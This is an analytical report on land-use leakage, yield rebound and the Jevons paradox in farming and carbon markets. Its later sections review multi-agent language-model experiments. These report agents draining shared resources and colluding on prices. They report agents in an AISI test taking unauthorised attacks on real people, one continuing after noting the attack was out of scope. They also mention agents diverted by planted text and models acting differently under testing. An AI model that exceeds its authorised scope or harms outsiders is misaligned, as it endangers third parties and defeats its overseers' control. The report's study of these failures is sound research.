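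According to the University of Cambridge, the gain for species in Brazil would be around five times the harm elsewhere, because most of the replacement soy would come from countries with less wildlife to lose. In the British case, however, the harm elsewhere could be five times the gain at home. Australian oilseed rape accounts for 40 percent of that harm, but the rest would still be about three times the gain.

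Balmford and colleagues describe these calculations as deliberately simplified. The assumption of 100 percent displacement is at the top of the range for market leakage measured in tonnes. They note that the harm abroad would shrink in proportion if other countries replaced less of the harvest or replaced some of it by raising yields.

| Share of the lost harvest that other countries replace | Net effect in Brazil, per 100 units of local gain | Net effect in Britain, per 100 units of local gain |
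|---|---|---|
| 100% | +80 | −400 |
| 80% | +84 | −300 |
| 37.5% | +93 | −88 |
| 20% | +96 | 0 |

In the Brazilian case, the choice of leakage rate hardly matters. The British project does net harm unless other countries replace less than a fifth of the harvest, which seems unlikely for a rich country that can easily import grain. The conclusion therefore depends less on the 100 percent assumption than it appears to, at least for typical cropland. It would be different for a British field that grows very little or holds species found nowhere else. It would also be different for someone who cares mainly about having skylarks nearby, since the calculation weights species by extinction risk and gives British wildlife no extra weight.

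### What carbon markets add

Climate policy is a useful comparison because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it enters the air, so differences in wildlife between countries can't complicate the result. In an emissions trading system, a government limits the total emissions of certain firms and lets them trade permits to emit. In 2025, 38 such systems covered about 23 percent of the world's emissions. If permits make steel more expensive to produce inside the system, buyers may import it or steelmakers may build their next plant elsewhere.

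Falling prices can also cause leakage. When firms inside the system burn less coal, coal becomes cheaper and people outside burn more. The formula for wheat applies with the two elasticities exchanged, so leakage is d / (e + d), where e is the supply elasticity and d is now the demand elasticity of buyers outside. How much harm moves therefore depends on whether producers or consumers cut back, even in the same market. With a supply elasticity of 0.8 and a demand elasticity of 0.2, a cut in production leaks 80 percent, while an equal cut in consumption leaks 20 percent.

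The review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports that leakage ranged from −8.25 to 90 percent in 25 modelling studies, with a mean of 27 percent. Leakage can be negative when a carbon price leads firms to develop cleaner technology that then spreads to other countries.

Chen and colleagues also used 217 estimates to test which features of a study went along with high or low leakage. For each additional 10 percent of world emissions that a system covered, estimated leakage was about 4.7 percentage points lower. In one study they cite, leakage through trade competition fell from 28 to 3 percent when China joined Europe's effort. Lower leakage with wider coverage is what one would expect if leakage depends on there being unrestrained places where activity can move, and it matches the pattern in the Brazilian soy simulations.

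Wider coverage doesn't always lower leakage, however. In the forestry model that Daigneault and colleagues used, new projects leaked more in landscapes that already had many of them. Daigneault's estimate of leakage from postponed harvests was 15–35 percent at current coverage and 35–40 percent if forest carbon projects became much more common. Covering more of an industry with one binding limit seems to work differently from enrolling more forests in voluntary projects, so a leakage rate from one can't simply be applied to the other.

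Policies designed to reduce leakage, such as charges on carbon-intensive imports, lowered estimated leakage by about 9 percentage points but didn't eliminate it. The choice of model made a larger difference, with whole-economy models giving rates 17 points lower than other models, many of which covered only energy or a single heavy industry. The level of the carbon price explained surprisingly little of the variation in the estimates.

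Studies of what firms actually did give a mixed picture. Chen and colleagues grouped them by the route that leakage might take:

| Possible route | What the studies found, taken together |
|---|---|
| Imports and exports of goods | No significant effect |
| Electricity trade between US states | A small, significant rise in coal power outside the regulated states; a larger but very uncertain rise in other power |
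| Transfers within a firm | No significant effect overall, though there was some in China's trial schemes |
| New investment | A significant shift to places outside the system |

Electricity is easy to replace, because a power station across the state line can supply the same grid. Much of the replacement power came from gas, which is cleaner than the coal power it often displaced, so again the harm moved less than the activity did. In Japan, firms with sites under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites too. China's trial schemes pushed investment away even though their carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne.

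The lack of an effect on trade in goods is partly a result of policy, because most of these studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries large numbers of free permits. It is therefore not clear evidence that the models exaggerate leakage. The studies of investment suggest that the models may also miss some leakage, since many models assume that capital can't move between countries. But some of those studies count new subsidiaries, which doesn't measure how many tonnes of carbon moved with them. None of the studies of actual outcomes can measure leakage across the whole economy, so they can't show whether 27 percent is too high or too low.

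### Choosing a figure

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from where they measure leakage. Those that found the least leakage from forest protection mostly used satellite images of nearby land, which can show clearing by a displaced rancher but not distant clearing in response to the price of beef. Those that found the most usually modelled markets, and their results depend on elasticities that are hard to estimate. The first method could find no leakage from a forest project and the second could find a great deal from the same project, and both results could be correct.

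The rest of the spread reflects real differences in demand, in where replacement goods come from, and in policy. Builders who need lumber will pay more for it, while buyers of some other goods will do without. Replacement soy can come from an old field in Iowa or from newly cleared forest in the Amazon. In Murray and colleagues' simulations, planting trees on 10 million acres of American farmland leaked between just under 20 and just over 40 percent of the carbon, depending on the region. A national programme that also charged landowners for clearing existing forest leaked only 7 to 17 percent.

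Most of the estimates lie between zero and 100 percent, so it is usually wrong to assume either no leakage or complete leakage. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) points out that many carbon-offset methods in effect assume zero leakage through prices. Using an average estimate instead would be more accurate on average, but it could still be badly wrong in a particular case.

Suppose the farm that gives up 10 tonnes of wheat gains 30 birds, and the replacement land loses 8 birds for each tonne it grows. An official who used the 27 percent mean from the carbon models would expect a net gain of about 8 birds. If leakage is actually 37.5 percent, the net gain is zero, and if it is 80 percent, there is a net loss of 34 birds. If the replacement land loses only 1 bird per tonne, the net gain is 20 birds even when all the wheat is replaced, so the official can approve the plan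 without knowing the leakage rate.

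## Whether better local performance reduces total pressure

Leakage happens because growers elsewhere respond when one farm produces less, and they also respond when it produces more. If an AI system doubles the wheat a farm gets from each hectare, other growers might plough less land because the farm has taken some of their customers. But the farm itself might plough more, because each hectare is now more profitable. The case for a narrow objective depends a good deal on which response is larger.

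### Borlaug's hypothesis and the Jevons paradox

Borlaug's hypothesis is that higher yields leave more land for nature. Hertel (2012) points out in *Implications of Agricultural Productivity for Global Cropland Use and GHG Emissions* that Borlaug assumed the demand for food is fixed.

The Jevons paradox is that people can end up using more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed during the industrial revolution that better steam engines increased the demand for coal, even though each engine needed less coal for the same work. In farming, the paradox occurs when higher yields lead farmers to cultivate more land in total.

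In many real cases, a yield gain frees some land, but less than it could have. If it could have freed 100 hectares but frees only 60 because people buy more food, the rebound is 40 percent. When rebound exceeds 100 percent, land use grows. Economists call this backfire, and the term "Jevons paradox" applies only to this case.

Both claims are about what higher yields cause. Borlaug can be right even if farmland grows for fifty years, as long as rising population and incomes would have made it grow even more without the higher yields.

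### How demand decides the outcome

The land a crop needs is the amount people want divided by the yield. If people want 200 tonnes and farmers get 2 tonnes per hectare, they need 100 hectares. If yields double and people still want 200 tonnes, 50 hectares are enough. If demand rises to 300 tonnes, farmers need 75 hectares. Land use grows only if demand more than doubles, for example to 500 tonnes, which would need 125 hectares.

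Demand grows because food gets cheaper. Suppose a new method makes every input twice as productive. A tonne then costs half as much to grow, and competition halves the price. With a demand elasticity of d, people want 2^d times as much food, and land use changes by a factor of 2^(d−1).

| Demand elasticity, d | Demand, as a multiple of the old level | Hectares needed, if farmers used 100 before |
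|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 141 |

The elasticity of demand, d, matters because it determines whether buyers or farmers keep most of the savings. Villoria (2026), in *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land*, gives an example in which costs fall by 10 percent and d is 0.2. The price then drops by 12.5 percent, and buyers take only 2.5 percent more. Because the price falls more than the cost, land earns less and farmers have less reason to clear more of it. If demand is very elastic, farmers can sell much more with hardly any fall in price, so they keep most of the savings as profit and clearing new land becomes worthwhile.

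Hertel derives the same dividing line from a fuller model, in which the rent of land also adjusts. If productivity rises by g percent, land use changes by

g × v(d − 1) / (v + s(1 − k) + kd)

percent. Here v is the elasticity of land supply (how readily new land comes into use when rents rise), s measures how easily farmers can substitute other inputs for land, and k is land's share of costs. The denominator is positive, so land use grows if d is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The size of the change depends heavily on v. With d at 3, s at 0.5 and k at 0.3, a 10 percent gain in productivity expands farmland by 5.7 percent if v is 0.5, but by only 1.5 percent if v is 0.1.

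This reasoning applies to better technology, which gets more out of the same inputs. A farmer can also raise yields by buying more fertiliser, but that doesn't by itself make a tonne cheaper to grow, so buyers have less reason to buy more and farmers have less reason to expand. Yield figures combine both kinds of gain, so Villoria prefers total factor productivity, the ratio of output to all inputs combined.

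### From one farm to the whole world

People eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, so world demand for food is inelastic. A single farm faces a different demand, because it can take customers from other growers. Villoria gives a formula for the elasticity that a region faces when it produces a share a of world output and growers elsewhere have a supply elasticity of e:

(d + (1 − a)e) / a

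With the elasticities from the earlier wheat example (0.2 for demand and 0.8 for supply), the results are:

| Region's share of world output | Demand elasticity it faces | Effect of better technology on its own farmland |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | Shrinks |
| 50% | 1.2 | Grows |
| 10% | 9.2 | Grows |
| 1% | 99 | Grows |

In this example, better technology would reduce a region's farmland only if the region grew more than about 56 percent of the world's wheat. The same invention can therefore expand farmland in the region that adopts it, as in the Jevons paradox, while reducing farmland worldwide, as Borlaug hypothesized. A village that can't sell to outsiders is an exception because, like the world as a whole, it has only its own people to feed.

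The global effect also depends on how much land other growers give up. Suppose a region grows 100 tonnes on 100 hectares. Its yield doubles to 2 tonnes per hectare, and it expands to 150 hectares, producing 300 tonnes. With the same elasticities, growers elsewhere cut back by 8 tonnes for every 10 extra tonnes, so the region's 200 extra tonnes displace 160 tonnes. If the other growers also get 2 tonnes per hectare, they release 80 hectares, which more than offsets the region's 50 extra hectares, and total farmland falls by 30 hectares. If they get 4 tonnes per hectare, they release only 40 hectares, and total farmland rises by 10.

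Hertel, Navin Ramankutty and Uris Baldos found that a future green revolution in Africa could have the second result. Purdue University's *Agricultural revolution in Africa could increase global carbon emissions* (2014) describes their simulations, which covered 2025 to 2050. If the world's crop markets stayed as separate as in the past, faster progress in Africa would lower global carbon emissions. With fully integrated markets, the same progress would add 1.8 million hectares to the world's cropland, because low-yielding African fields would replace higher-yielding fields elsewhere.

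The problem would be temporary. In the example, if the region's yield later reaches 4 tonnes per hectare on the same 150 hectares, it grows 500 tonnes more than it did at the start. Growers elsewhere cut back by 400 tonnes and release 100 hectares, so the world uses 50 fewer hectares than at the start. In the African simulations this turning point comes after roughly 20 years of sustained progress, but reaching it doesn't restore forest that farmers cleared in the meantime.

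Higher yields can also reduce the total area farmed while causing forest loss in some places. The Breakthrough Institute's *Raising Agricultural Yields Spares Land*, which argues strongly for higher yields, cites a study of better oil palms in Indonesia and Malaysia. According to the study, the palms would spare 300,000 hectares worldwide, much of it in Brazil, India and Canada, but Indonesia and Malaysia would lose 112,000 hectares of tropical forest.

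Villoria tested the pattern with records from 70 countries for 2001 to 2010, using a regression that allowed for trade and for changes in demand and costs. The estimates suggest that higher productivity reduced domestic cropland in only six countries: India, China, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey and Bangladesh. In most of the others, it had little effect or increased cropland, with the largest increases in exporters such as Canada, the United States and Brazil. Including land abroad reversed the result almost everywhere. Productivity gains increased world cropland only when they occurred in Canada, Argentina, Australia or Côte d'Ivoire.

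Villoria estimates that a 1 percent rise in productivity worldwide reduces global cropland by 0.34 percent. With fixed demand, cropland would fall by about 1 percent, so the rebound is about two-thirds. This is close to the rebound of roughly 70 percent at which Balmford and colleagues expected land sparing to lose its advantage in Ghana and India. But a world average is a poor guide to two countries, and India is one of the few where the estimates show domestic cropland savings.

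### Comparing history with a world without the gains

In *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*, Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025) simulated world farming from 1961 to 2015 twice, once with the improved crop varieties that farmers in developing countries adopted and once without them. The model divides the world's cropland into about 120,000 cells, each roughly 27 kilometres across at the equator, and links them through regional and world markets.

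In the run with the improved varieties, the world grew 226 million tonnes more crops than in the run without them, and crop prices were 1.72 percent lower. Cropland was a net 16.03 million hectares smaller (95 percent range 12.33 to 20.89 million). It generally grew in the cells where farmers adopted the new varieties and earned more from them, including parts of southern South America and eastern Africa. It shrank in places that gained little from the new varieties but still faced lower prices. Baldos and colleagues estimate that the smaller area saved about 1,043 threatened plant and animal species from extinction, although the figure for plants is very uncertain.

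The 16 million hectares are the difference between two simulated histories. Cropland grew over the period, and in the model it would have grown by 16 million hectares more without the new varieties. Purdue University's *New study assesses impact of agricultural research investments on biodiversity, land use* describes this same difference when it reports that global croplands "decreased" by more than 39 million acres.

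Other estimates also show that land was saved, but they differ on how much. An earlier model, described at the start of the farming debate, put the saving from improved varieties at 18 to 27 million hectares. The 2014 model by Hertel, Ramankutty and Baldos put it at 144 million. Baldos and colleagues now think that the 2014 model may have exaggerated changes in cropland, because it ignored how much cultivable land each place had left. Villoria's regression gives 173 million hectares for 1991 to 2010 alone, but that figure covers all productivity growth, while the others cover only improved varieties.

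The agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulations start from low estimates of how strongly people respond to food prices, and under Hertel's rule, low estimates imply that worldwide progress must save land. Villoria's regression relies more on recorded changes in cropland, so it is better evidence that the saving is real, but it still assumes that demand would have been the same without the progress.

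### What the records of yields and land show

Pellegrini and Fernández (2018), in *Crop intensification, land use, and on-farm energy-use efficiency*, studied the 58 countries that grow 95 percent of the world's crops. From 1961 to 2014, production roughly tripled, cultivated land grew by 10 percent, and the energy that went into fertiliser, fuel and machinery grew by a factor of 2.6. Farmers produced more per hectare and, in recent decades, more per unit of energy, yet they used more of both land and energy. Pellegrini and Fernández say this fits the Jevons paradox.

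Cultivated land grew from 1,234 million hectares in 1961 to 1,361 million in 2014 as yields rose, but this doesn't show that higher yields caused the expansion. The 2014 harvest would have needed about 3,700 million hectares at 1961 yields, and the 1961 harvest only about 450 million at 2014 yields. Almost any theory would put the actual area between these two figures, because the population more than doubled and became richer. Pellegrini and Fernández agree with Baldos and colleagues that farmers would have cleared much more land if yields had not risen. Pellegrini and Fernández also warn, correctly, that efficiency alone didn't stop farmland from expanding.

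*Six decades of global crop yield increase and cropland expansion* (Winkler, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) maps yields and cropland from 1960 to 2020 at a resolution of one kilometre. Farmers brought 409 million hectares into cultivation and abandoned 255 million, a net increase in cropland of about 10 percent. Rich countries mostly raised yields and gave up cropland, while Brazil, Indonesia and other emerging tropical countries greatly increased both yields and cropland.

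Winkler and colleagues then tested whether changes in yield helped predict later changes in cropland within each climate and soil zone of each country. In about 7 percent of zones, higher yields preceded less cropland, and in another 7 percent they preceded more. In 68 percent, neither yield nor area helped predict the other. Chance alone would produce a link from yield to area in about 5 percent of zones, so the signal is weak. The test also can't detect whether higher yields in one country reduce clearing in another, which is the effect that matters most to Borlaug's hypothesis.

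Yield and farmed area can also be correlated because a change in area changes the average yield. Winkler and colleagues note that when European farmers abandon poor land, the average yield of farmland goes up, although no field produces more than before.

Rodríguez García, Gaspart and colleagues (2020), in *Agricultural intensification and land use change*, tried to determine whether higher yields cause changes in land use, using records from 161 countries between 1961 and 2016. They used cointegration, a method that looks for lasting relationships between quantities that drift over time. In the long run, higher yields reduced the area under rice, and under wheat, rice and maize taken together. Higher yields increased the planted area for rubber, and for a group of crops that buyers can use as food, feed or fuel (sugarcane, oil palm and soybean). We would expect this difference from the elasticity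 of demand, since people don't eat much more bread when wheat is cheap, but industry can find new uses for palm oil.

They measured land only inside the country where yields rose. Higher yields could therefore expand farmland in a soy-exporting country and still reduce the total area farmed worldwide. They also counted a field twice if it was harvested twice a year, so some of the apparent expansion may be a second crop on the same field.

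### Where improvements draw in more land

On a farming frontier, a shortage of labour or money often limits expansion, and an improvement that saves the scarce input removes that limit. Villoria describes how herbicide-resistant soybeans let Brazilian farmers manage larger fields with fewer workers, which encouraged them to clear more of the Amazon and the Cerrado. In Indonesia, irrigation for lowland rice drew workers away from the forest edge, while hand tractors led to more clearing. An AI system that lets one person run several farms would also save labour, so on a frontier it would probably lead to more clearing, as the hand tractors did.

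The same improvement can also have different effects depending on how much land is available. One study that Villoria cites attributes 44 percent of new cropland on Brazil's frontier, or 5.5 million hectares, to growing two crops a year, even though this practice should save land. In long-settled parts of Brazil, the practice had no significant effect on cropland.

Places with poor access to markets show the opposite pattern. In Uganda, a programme that taught farmers to use manure and grow several crops together reduced deforestation by 14 percent. Villoria cites evidence that extreme heat, which lowers productivity, leads farmers to clear more land, most of all where demand for food is least elastic.

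Early reductions in forest clearing may not last. Lowland irrigation in Palawan had halved upland clearing, but households eventually had enough money to plant valuable crops on the hillsides, and according to Villoria they cleared more forest to do it.

### What a narrow objective needs from its surroundings

A farm system that optimizes only for yield or profit serves the wider goal if demand for its product is limited, or if something keeps the land it frees out of production.

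Whether demand is limited depends on how many farms use the system as well as on the crop. A single wheat farm that adopts it has a strong incentive to expand because the price of wheat doesn't change, but if every wheat farm adopts it, the price falls and the world needs less land. The system's objective is the same in both cases, so a developer who tests the system on one farm will see the expansion but not the saving in land. A developer also can't assume that demand is limited by how much people can eat, because 40 percent of the world's crop calories in 2020 went to animal feed and 5 percent to biofuels. Demand for biofuel can respond strongly to price when oil is expensive, but it hardly responds when the law requires a fixed amount.

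Demand can also grow faster than productivity. World agricultural productivity rose by 2 percent a year from 2001 to 2010 but by only 0.45 percent a year from 2021 to 2023. With gains that small, population and income growth can expand farmland even if every gain saves some land.

Protection works by lowering v, the elasticity of land supply in Hertel's formula. In the earlier example, with d at 3 and a 10 percent gain in productivity, farmland grew by 5.7 percent and land rents rose by 11 percent. If a law prevents any new clearing, v is zero and farmland stays the same, but rents rise by 16 percent. Better performance by the farm system therefore increases what an owner stands to gain by breaking or changing that law.

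If demand is elastic and the land is unprotected, better local performance increases total pressure even as every figure per tonne improves. A limit on water or fertiliser per tonne wouldn't prevent this, since a farm can meet it and still double in size. A limit on the farm's total area or water use would stop it from expanding, but its neighbours could still expand.

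## What experiments with AI agents show

A developer might try to prevent this by telling every farm's system to consider the whole district as well as its own harvest. Nobody can rerun a real district with different instructions, so the evidence on whether this would work comes mainly from simulations in which several language models share a scarce resource, such as computing power or stored electricity.

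### Telling agents to put the system first

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the closest test. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech for users, share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests add up to 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the server cuts them all:

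amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

Because the fraction is squared, asking for too much wastes capacity as well as dividing it unfairly.

| Requests, teraflops | Agent A receives | Each other agent receives | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| A asks for 8, the others for 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| A asks for 4, the others for 8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
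| Everyone asks for 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

In any single round, an agent gets the most computing power by asking for 8, whatever the others ask for. But if every agent asks for 8, each gets half of what it would get if they all asked for 4.

Huang and colleagues gave all the agents the same two goals but varied how the goals were ranked. Self-first agents were told to put the quality of their own work ahead of avoiding the cuts, system-first agents were told the opposite, and the remaining agents got no ranking. After each round, the agents saw how much the server had allocated and how far it had cut their requests.

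The system-first and unranked agents used the server more efficiently than the self-first agents, but none of the three groups stopped triggering the cuts. Some agents never lowered their requests and relied on others to do so. Huang and colleagues present the results in a chart and don't name the model they used, so the order of the groups is more informative than the size of the differences between them. Even the self-first agents had the wider goal as their second priority, so the test shows the effect of emphasizing that goal more, not of adding it.

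The difficulty may be partly that an agent can't keep the total below 20 by itself. If one agent asks for its fair share of 4 and the other four ask for 5, the server still cuts everyone. A fixed limit of 4 per agent would solve this without any guessing. Huang and colleagues also conclude that such systems may need hard limits or better ways to coordinate, because prompts only partly solved the problem.

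Another of their tests suggests that it matters how much agents must give up to serve the wider goal. Three agents had five rounds to divide up a three-step project, which succeeded only if each agent took a different step.

| What the agents were told, and what the steps paid | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Consider the system's interest | 3 of 6 |
| The same, plus a warning that the system fails if any step is left over | 1 of 6 |
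| The same warning, but one or two steps pay very little | 5 of 6 |

The low-reward steps earned 1 point for four units of time, while the others earned 4 or 5 points for the same time or less. When two of the steps were low-reward, all three runs failed. The agents knew that the project would fail if a step was left over, but they held back, hoping someone else would take it. With only six runs in each row, the apparent benefit of the warning could be due to chance. The effect of low rewards is larger and is what we would expect if agents give the wider goal some weight but not much.

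Changing what agents have to pay doesn't always help either. Huang and colleagues had three profit-seeking agents, A, B and C, queue for a processor that offered 20 cheap hours, when their jobs needed 30 hours in total. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to promote each other until they had used all 20 hours, and B never started. A fee of $80 per promotion made the alliance less attractive, and it didn't last, but the fee didn't reserve any time for B. A and C had used 16 of the cheap hours by then, so only four were left. B's first stage needed six, so B still couldn't afford to begin.

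### A private goal and a shared reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents behave when nobody asks them to protect a shared resource. Four copies of the same model each managed one user's electricity. Each user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, a gap of 2.75 kWh. An agent could fill the gap from a shared reserve, switch off some of the user's demand, or fall back on the grid.

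Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see how much the others took, and they didn't know when the run would end.

The reserve starts with 30 kWh and can hold 60. If it contains S kWh, it regrows in each round by

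r × S × (1 − S/60)

Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the combined gap at 11 kWh per round and varied only the regrowth rate, r. They ran each model ten times at each rate, with 24 rounds per run. The table shows how far the reserve fell short of its half-full level, averaged over each run.

| Fastest possible regrowth, kWh per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
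|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents kept the reserve healthy unless it regrew too slowly to meet their needs. At the slowest regrowth rate, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. Faster regrowth didn't prevent this when the researchers raised demand to match.

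The agents needed little restraint to preserve the reserve. Wear aside, four agents that each took 2.75 kWh every night at the slowest rate would empty it in round ten. They would then be short by 11 kWh in every round, or about 160 kWh by round 24. If each agent instead did without 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5 percent of its demand, the reserve would never shrink. The group would give up about 44 kWh over the same period.

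The real agents held back somewhat, so the reserve lasted longer than ten rounds. At the slowest rate, they used an average of 17 to 40 kWh from the grid per run, depending on the model, and at least 93 percent of this came in the second half. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion self-defeating because the agents that caused it later ran short themselves. The grid figures alone don't prove this, since users would also have had to give up some electricity to preserve the reserve. The better evidence is that the reserve was almost empty at the end and could not regrow without new contributions, which is a failure for agents that are supposed to keep the power on indefinitely.

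Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely selfish users would act, depending on how much they cared about the future. If they valued electricity ten rounds ahead about 60 percent as much as electricity today, they would preserve the reserve for their own sake. If they valued it about 35 percent as much, they would drain the reserve roughly as far as the models did. These calculations considered only simple, unchanging strategies. The agents may also have drained the reserve because they misunderstood how it regrows, rather than because they cared too little about the future.

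If impatience was the cause, a narrow objective with a longer horizon might have been enough. The MONA training method uses short horizons to stop a system from carrying out harmful long-term plans, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that the same short-sightedness can let a group of agents ruin something they share. A longer horizon would probably help less in a larger group, because each member bears a smaller share of the damage it does. One of four users bears about a quarter of the damage it does to the reserve, while one of a thousand farms on the same groundwater bears hardly any.

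### Whether more capable agents do better

More reasoning helped only one of the three models in the energy test. When the researchers repeated the slowest-regrowth condition with greater reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 45.5 to 10.2 percent. GPT's rose from 39.4 to 46.3 percent and Grok's hardly changed, but both differences could be due to chance.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that more sophisticated agents can help or hurt collective outcomes, depending on how scarce a shared resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve only a few of them at once, such as charging points for electric cars, and the system overloads if too many try. In the simplest population, each agent tries at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number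 of agents. The more sophisticated populations use several different language models, adjust their behaviour to past results and, in the most elaborate version, form groups with similar agents.

With room for only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded the system 91.5 percent of the time, while the formula for the simplest population gives about 26 percent. With room for five, the simplest population overloads the system about 36 percent of the time and the most elaborate one almost never does. The two rates are equal when there is room for about half the agents, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups helped when capacity was scarce, because it limited how many agents moved together, but it did some harm when capacity was plentiful.

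The scoring helps explain why learning didn't prevent overloads. An agent gains a point if it holds back when the system overloads, or if it uses the system when there is room, so it earns points for predicting an overload correctly, not for preventing one. When there was room for only one agent, agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84 percent of the time while the system kept failing. Better learning would make agents better at earning points but wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of overloads.

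The models in this study are very small, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and one of them, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Each predicts the next number in a list of recent demand without reasoning about the situation, and a separate program turns the prediction into a chance of trying. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for cheap devices that work without a reliable internet connection. That may be so, but the result is weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave. Johnson also mentions a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game than smaller models, but those three are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

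The comparison also favours the simplest population in one respect. Its agents try at the right average rate because a designer who knew the capacity set that rate in advance, while the more sophisticated agents never learn the capacity. Part of the simple population's success under scarcity therefore comes from the designer's knowledge, and it isn't clear how the others would have done with the same help.

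### Knowing about an effect and acting on it

The agents in the energy test overused the resource even though they had read that heavy use could hurt the whole group, and even though those sharing the server saw the cuts after every round. To take account of others, a system needs to predict its effects on them and give those effects some weight. In the considerate rewards described earlier, better predictions change nothing if the weight on other people is zero.

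A more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, as it often does to find out what models can do. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack.

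An agent might act against outsiders for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. If it recognises the harm while it is working and goes ahead anyway, it needs to give harm to outsiders more weight. If it doesn't think about the harm at all, making it assess each serious action before taking it might be enough. This won't always work, though. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, one agent noted that its attack was outside the intended scope and then continued.

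Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks in the July test incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they wrongly believed they didn't need to. The incident is good evidence that developers can't rely on models to infer this limit, but it doesn't show how often the models would have manipulated people if they had been clearly told not to.

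Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that feedback about downstream damage reduced the harm agents did to absent teams without reducing how much they helped each other. A penalty for harm reduced both the harm and the help. This may be because a penalty makes helping riskier, whereas feedback can show an agent how to help more safely. But feedback requires someone to trace the damage to the action that caused it, so it cannot cover effects that pass through prices.

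### How far the simulations apply

Most of these experiments changed the agents' prompts rather than what their training rewarded. A system trained for years on a district's total harvest might behave quite differently from one given a sentence about the district in its prompt. The results are therefore better evidence about instructions than about wider objectives in general.

The amount of evidence also varies widely. The energy study has 180 runs, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the depletion, but all of them used one basic prompt and groups of identical models. The agents were never told to preserve the reserve, so the study can't show how much that instruction would have helped. Some of Huang and colleagues' conditions had only three runs. The comparison of feedback with penalties used a single model.

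Agents in the server and energy tests also couldn't negotiate. Real farmers who share groundwater can meet, agree on limits and notice who breaks them, and their AI systems might be able to do the same. But communication can also make things worse. When Huang and colleagues let groups of three selling agents exchange messages, some groups used the messages to keep prices high, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

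It is hard to tell how much of an agent's good behaviour in a simulation would carry over to real work. BACKDROP's agents almost always stayed within their task until they came across planted text, so a test without such text would have made them look much safer. Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested.

For a farm, the most important thing these experiments leave out is the outside world. The server always has five users and the reserve always has four, so if they all hold back, the resource recovers because nobody else is waiting to use it. But a wheat farm that holds back leaves room for other growers. Even if every agent had put the system first and stayed within its capacity, the experiments could not have shown whether that restraint moved the pressure somewhere else.

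## Setting the boundary of an objective in an open system

A developer who writes an objective for a real farm has to allow for those other growers. To see how much depends on them, consider an invented estate of 1,000 hectares whose owner is choosing between three plans. Under Plan A, the owner farms the whole estate at 8 tonnes per hectare. Under Plan B, the owner farms all of it less intensively, at 5 tonnes per hectare. Under Plan C, the owner farms 700 hectares at 8 tonnes per hectare and restores the other 300 to natural habitat. Land farmed at 8 tonnes holds 5 animals per hectare, land farmed at 5 tonnes holds 20, and restored land holds 100.

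If the estate grows less than it would under Plan A, other growers replace some of the difference. Suppose they clear land to do this, and each cleared hectare yields 4 tonnes and loses 90 animals. Each replaced tonne then means 22.5 fewer animals.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, tonnes | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Animals on the estate | 5,000 | 20,000 | 33,500 |
| Total animals compared with Plan A, no leakage | 0 | +15,000 | +28,500 |
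| The same, 30% leakage | 0 | −5,250 | +12,300 |
| The same, 80% leakage | 0 | −39,000 | −14,700 |

A system that maximises yield would choose Plan A, and a system that maximises wildlife on the estate would choose Plan C. At 80 percent leakage the yield system happens to make the better choice, and at 30 percent the wildlife system does. Plan C breaks even with Plan A at about 53 percent leakage, and Plan B does at about 22 percent.

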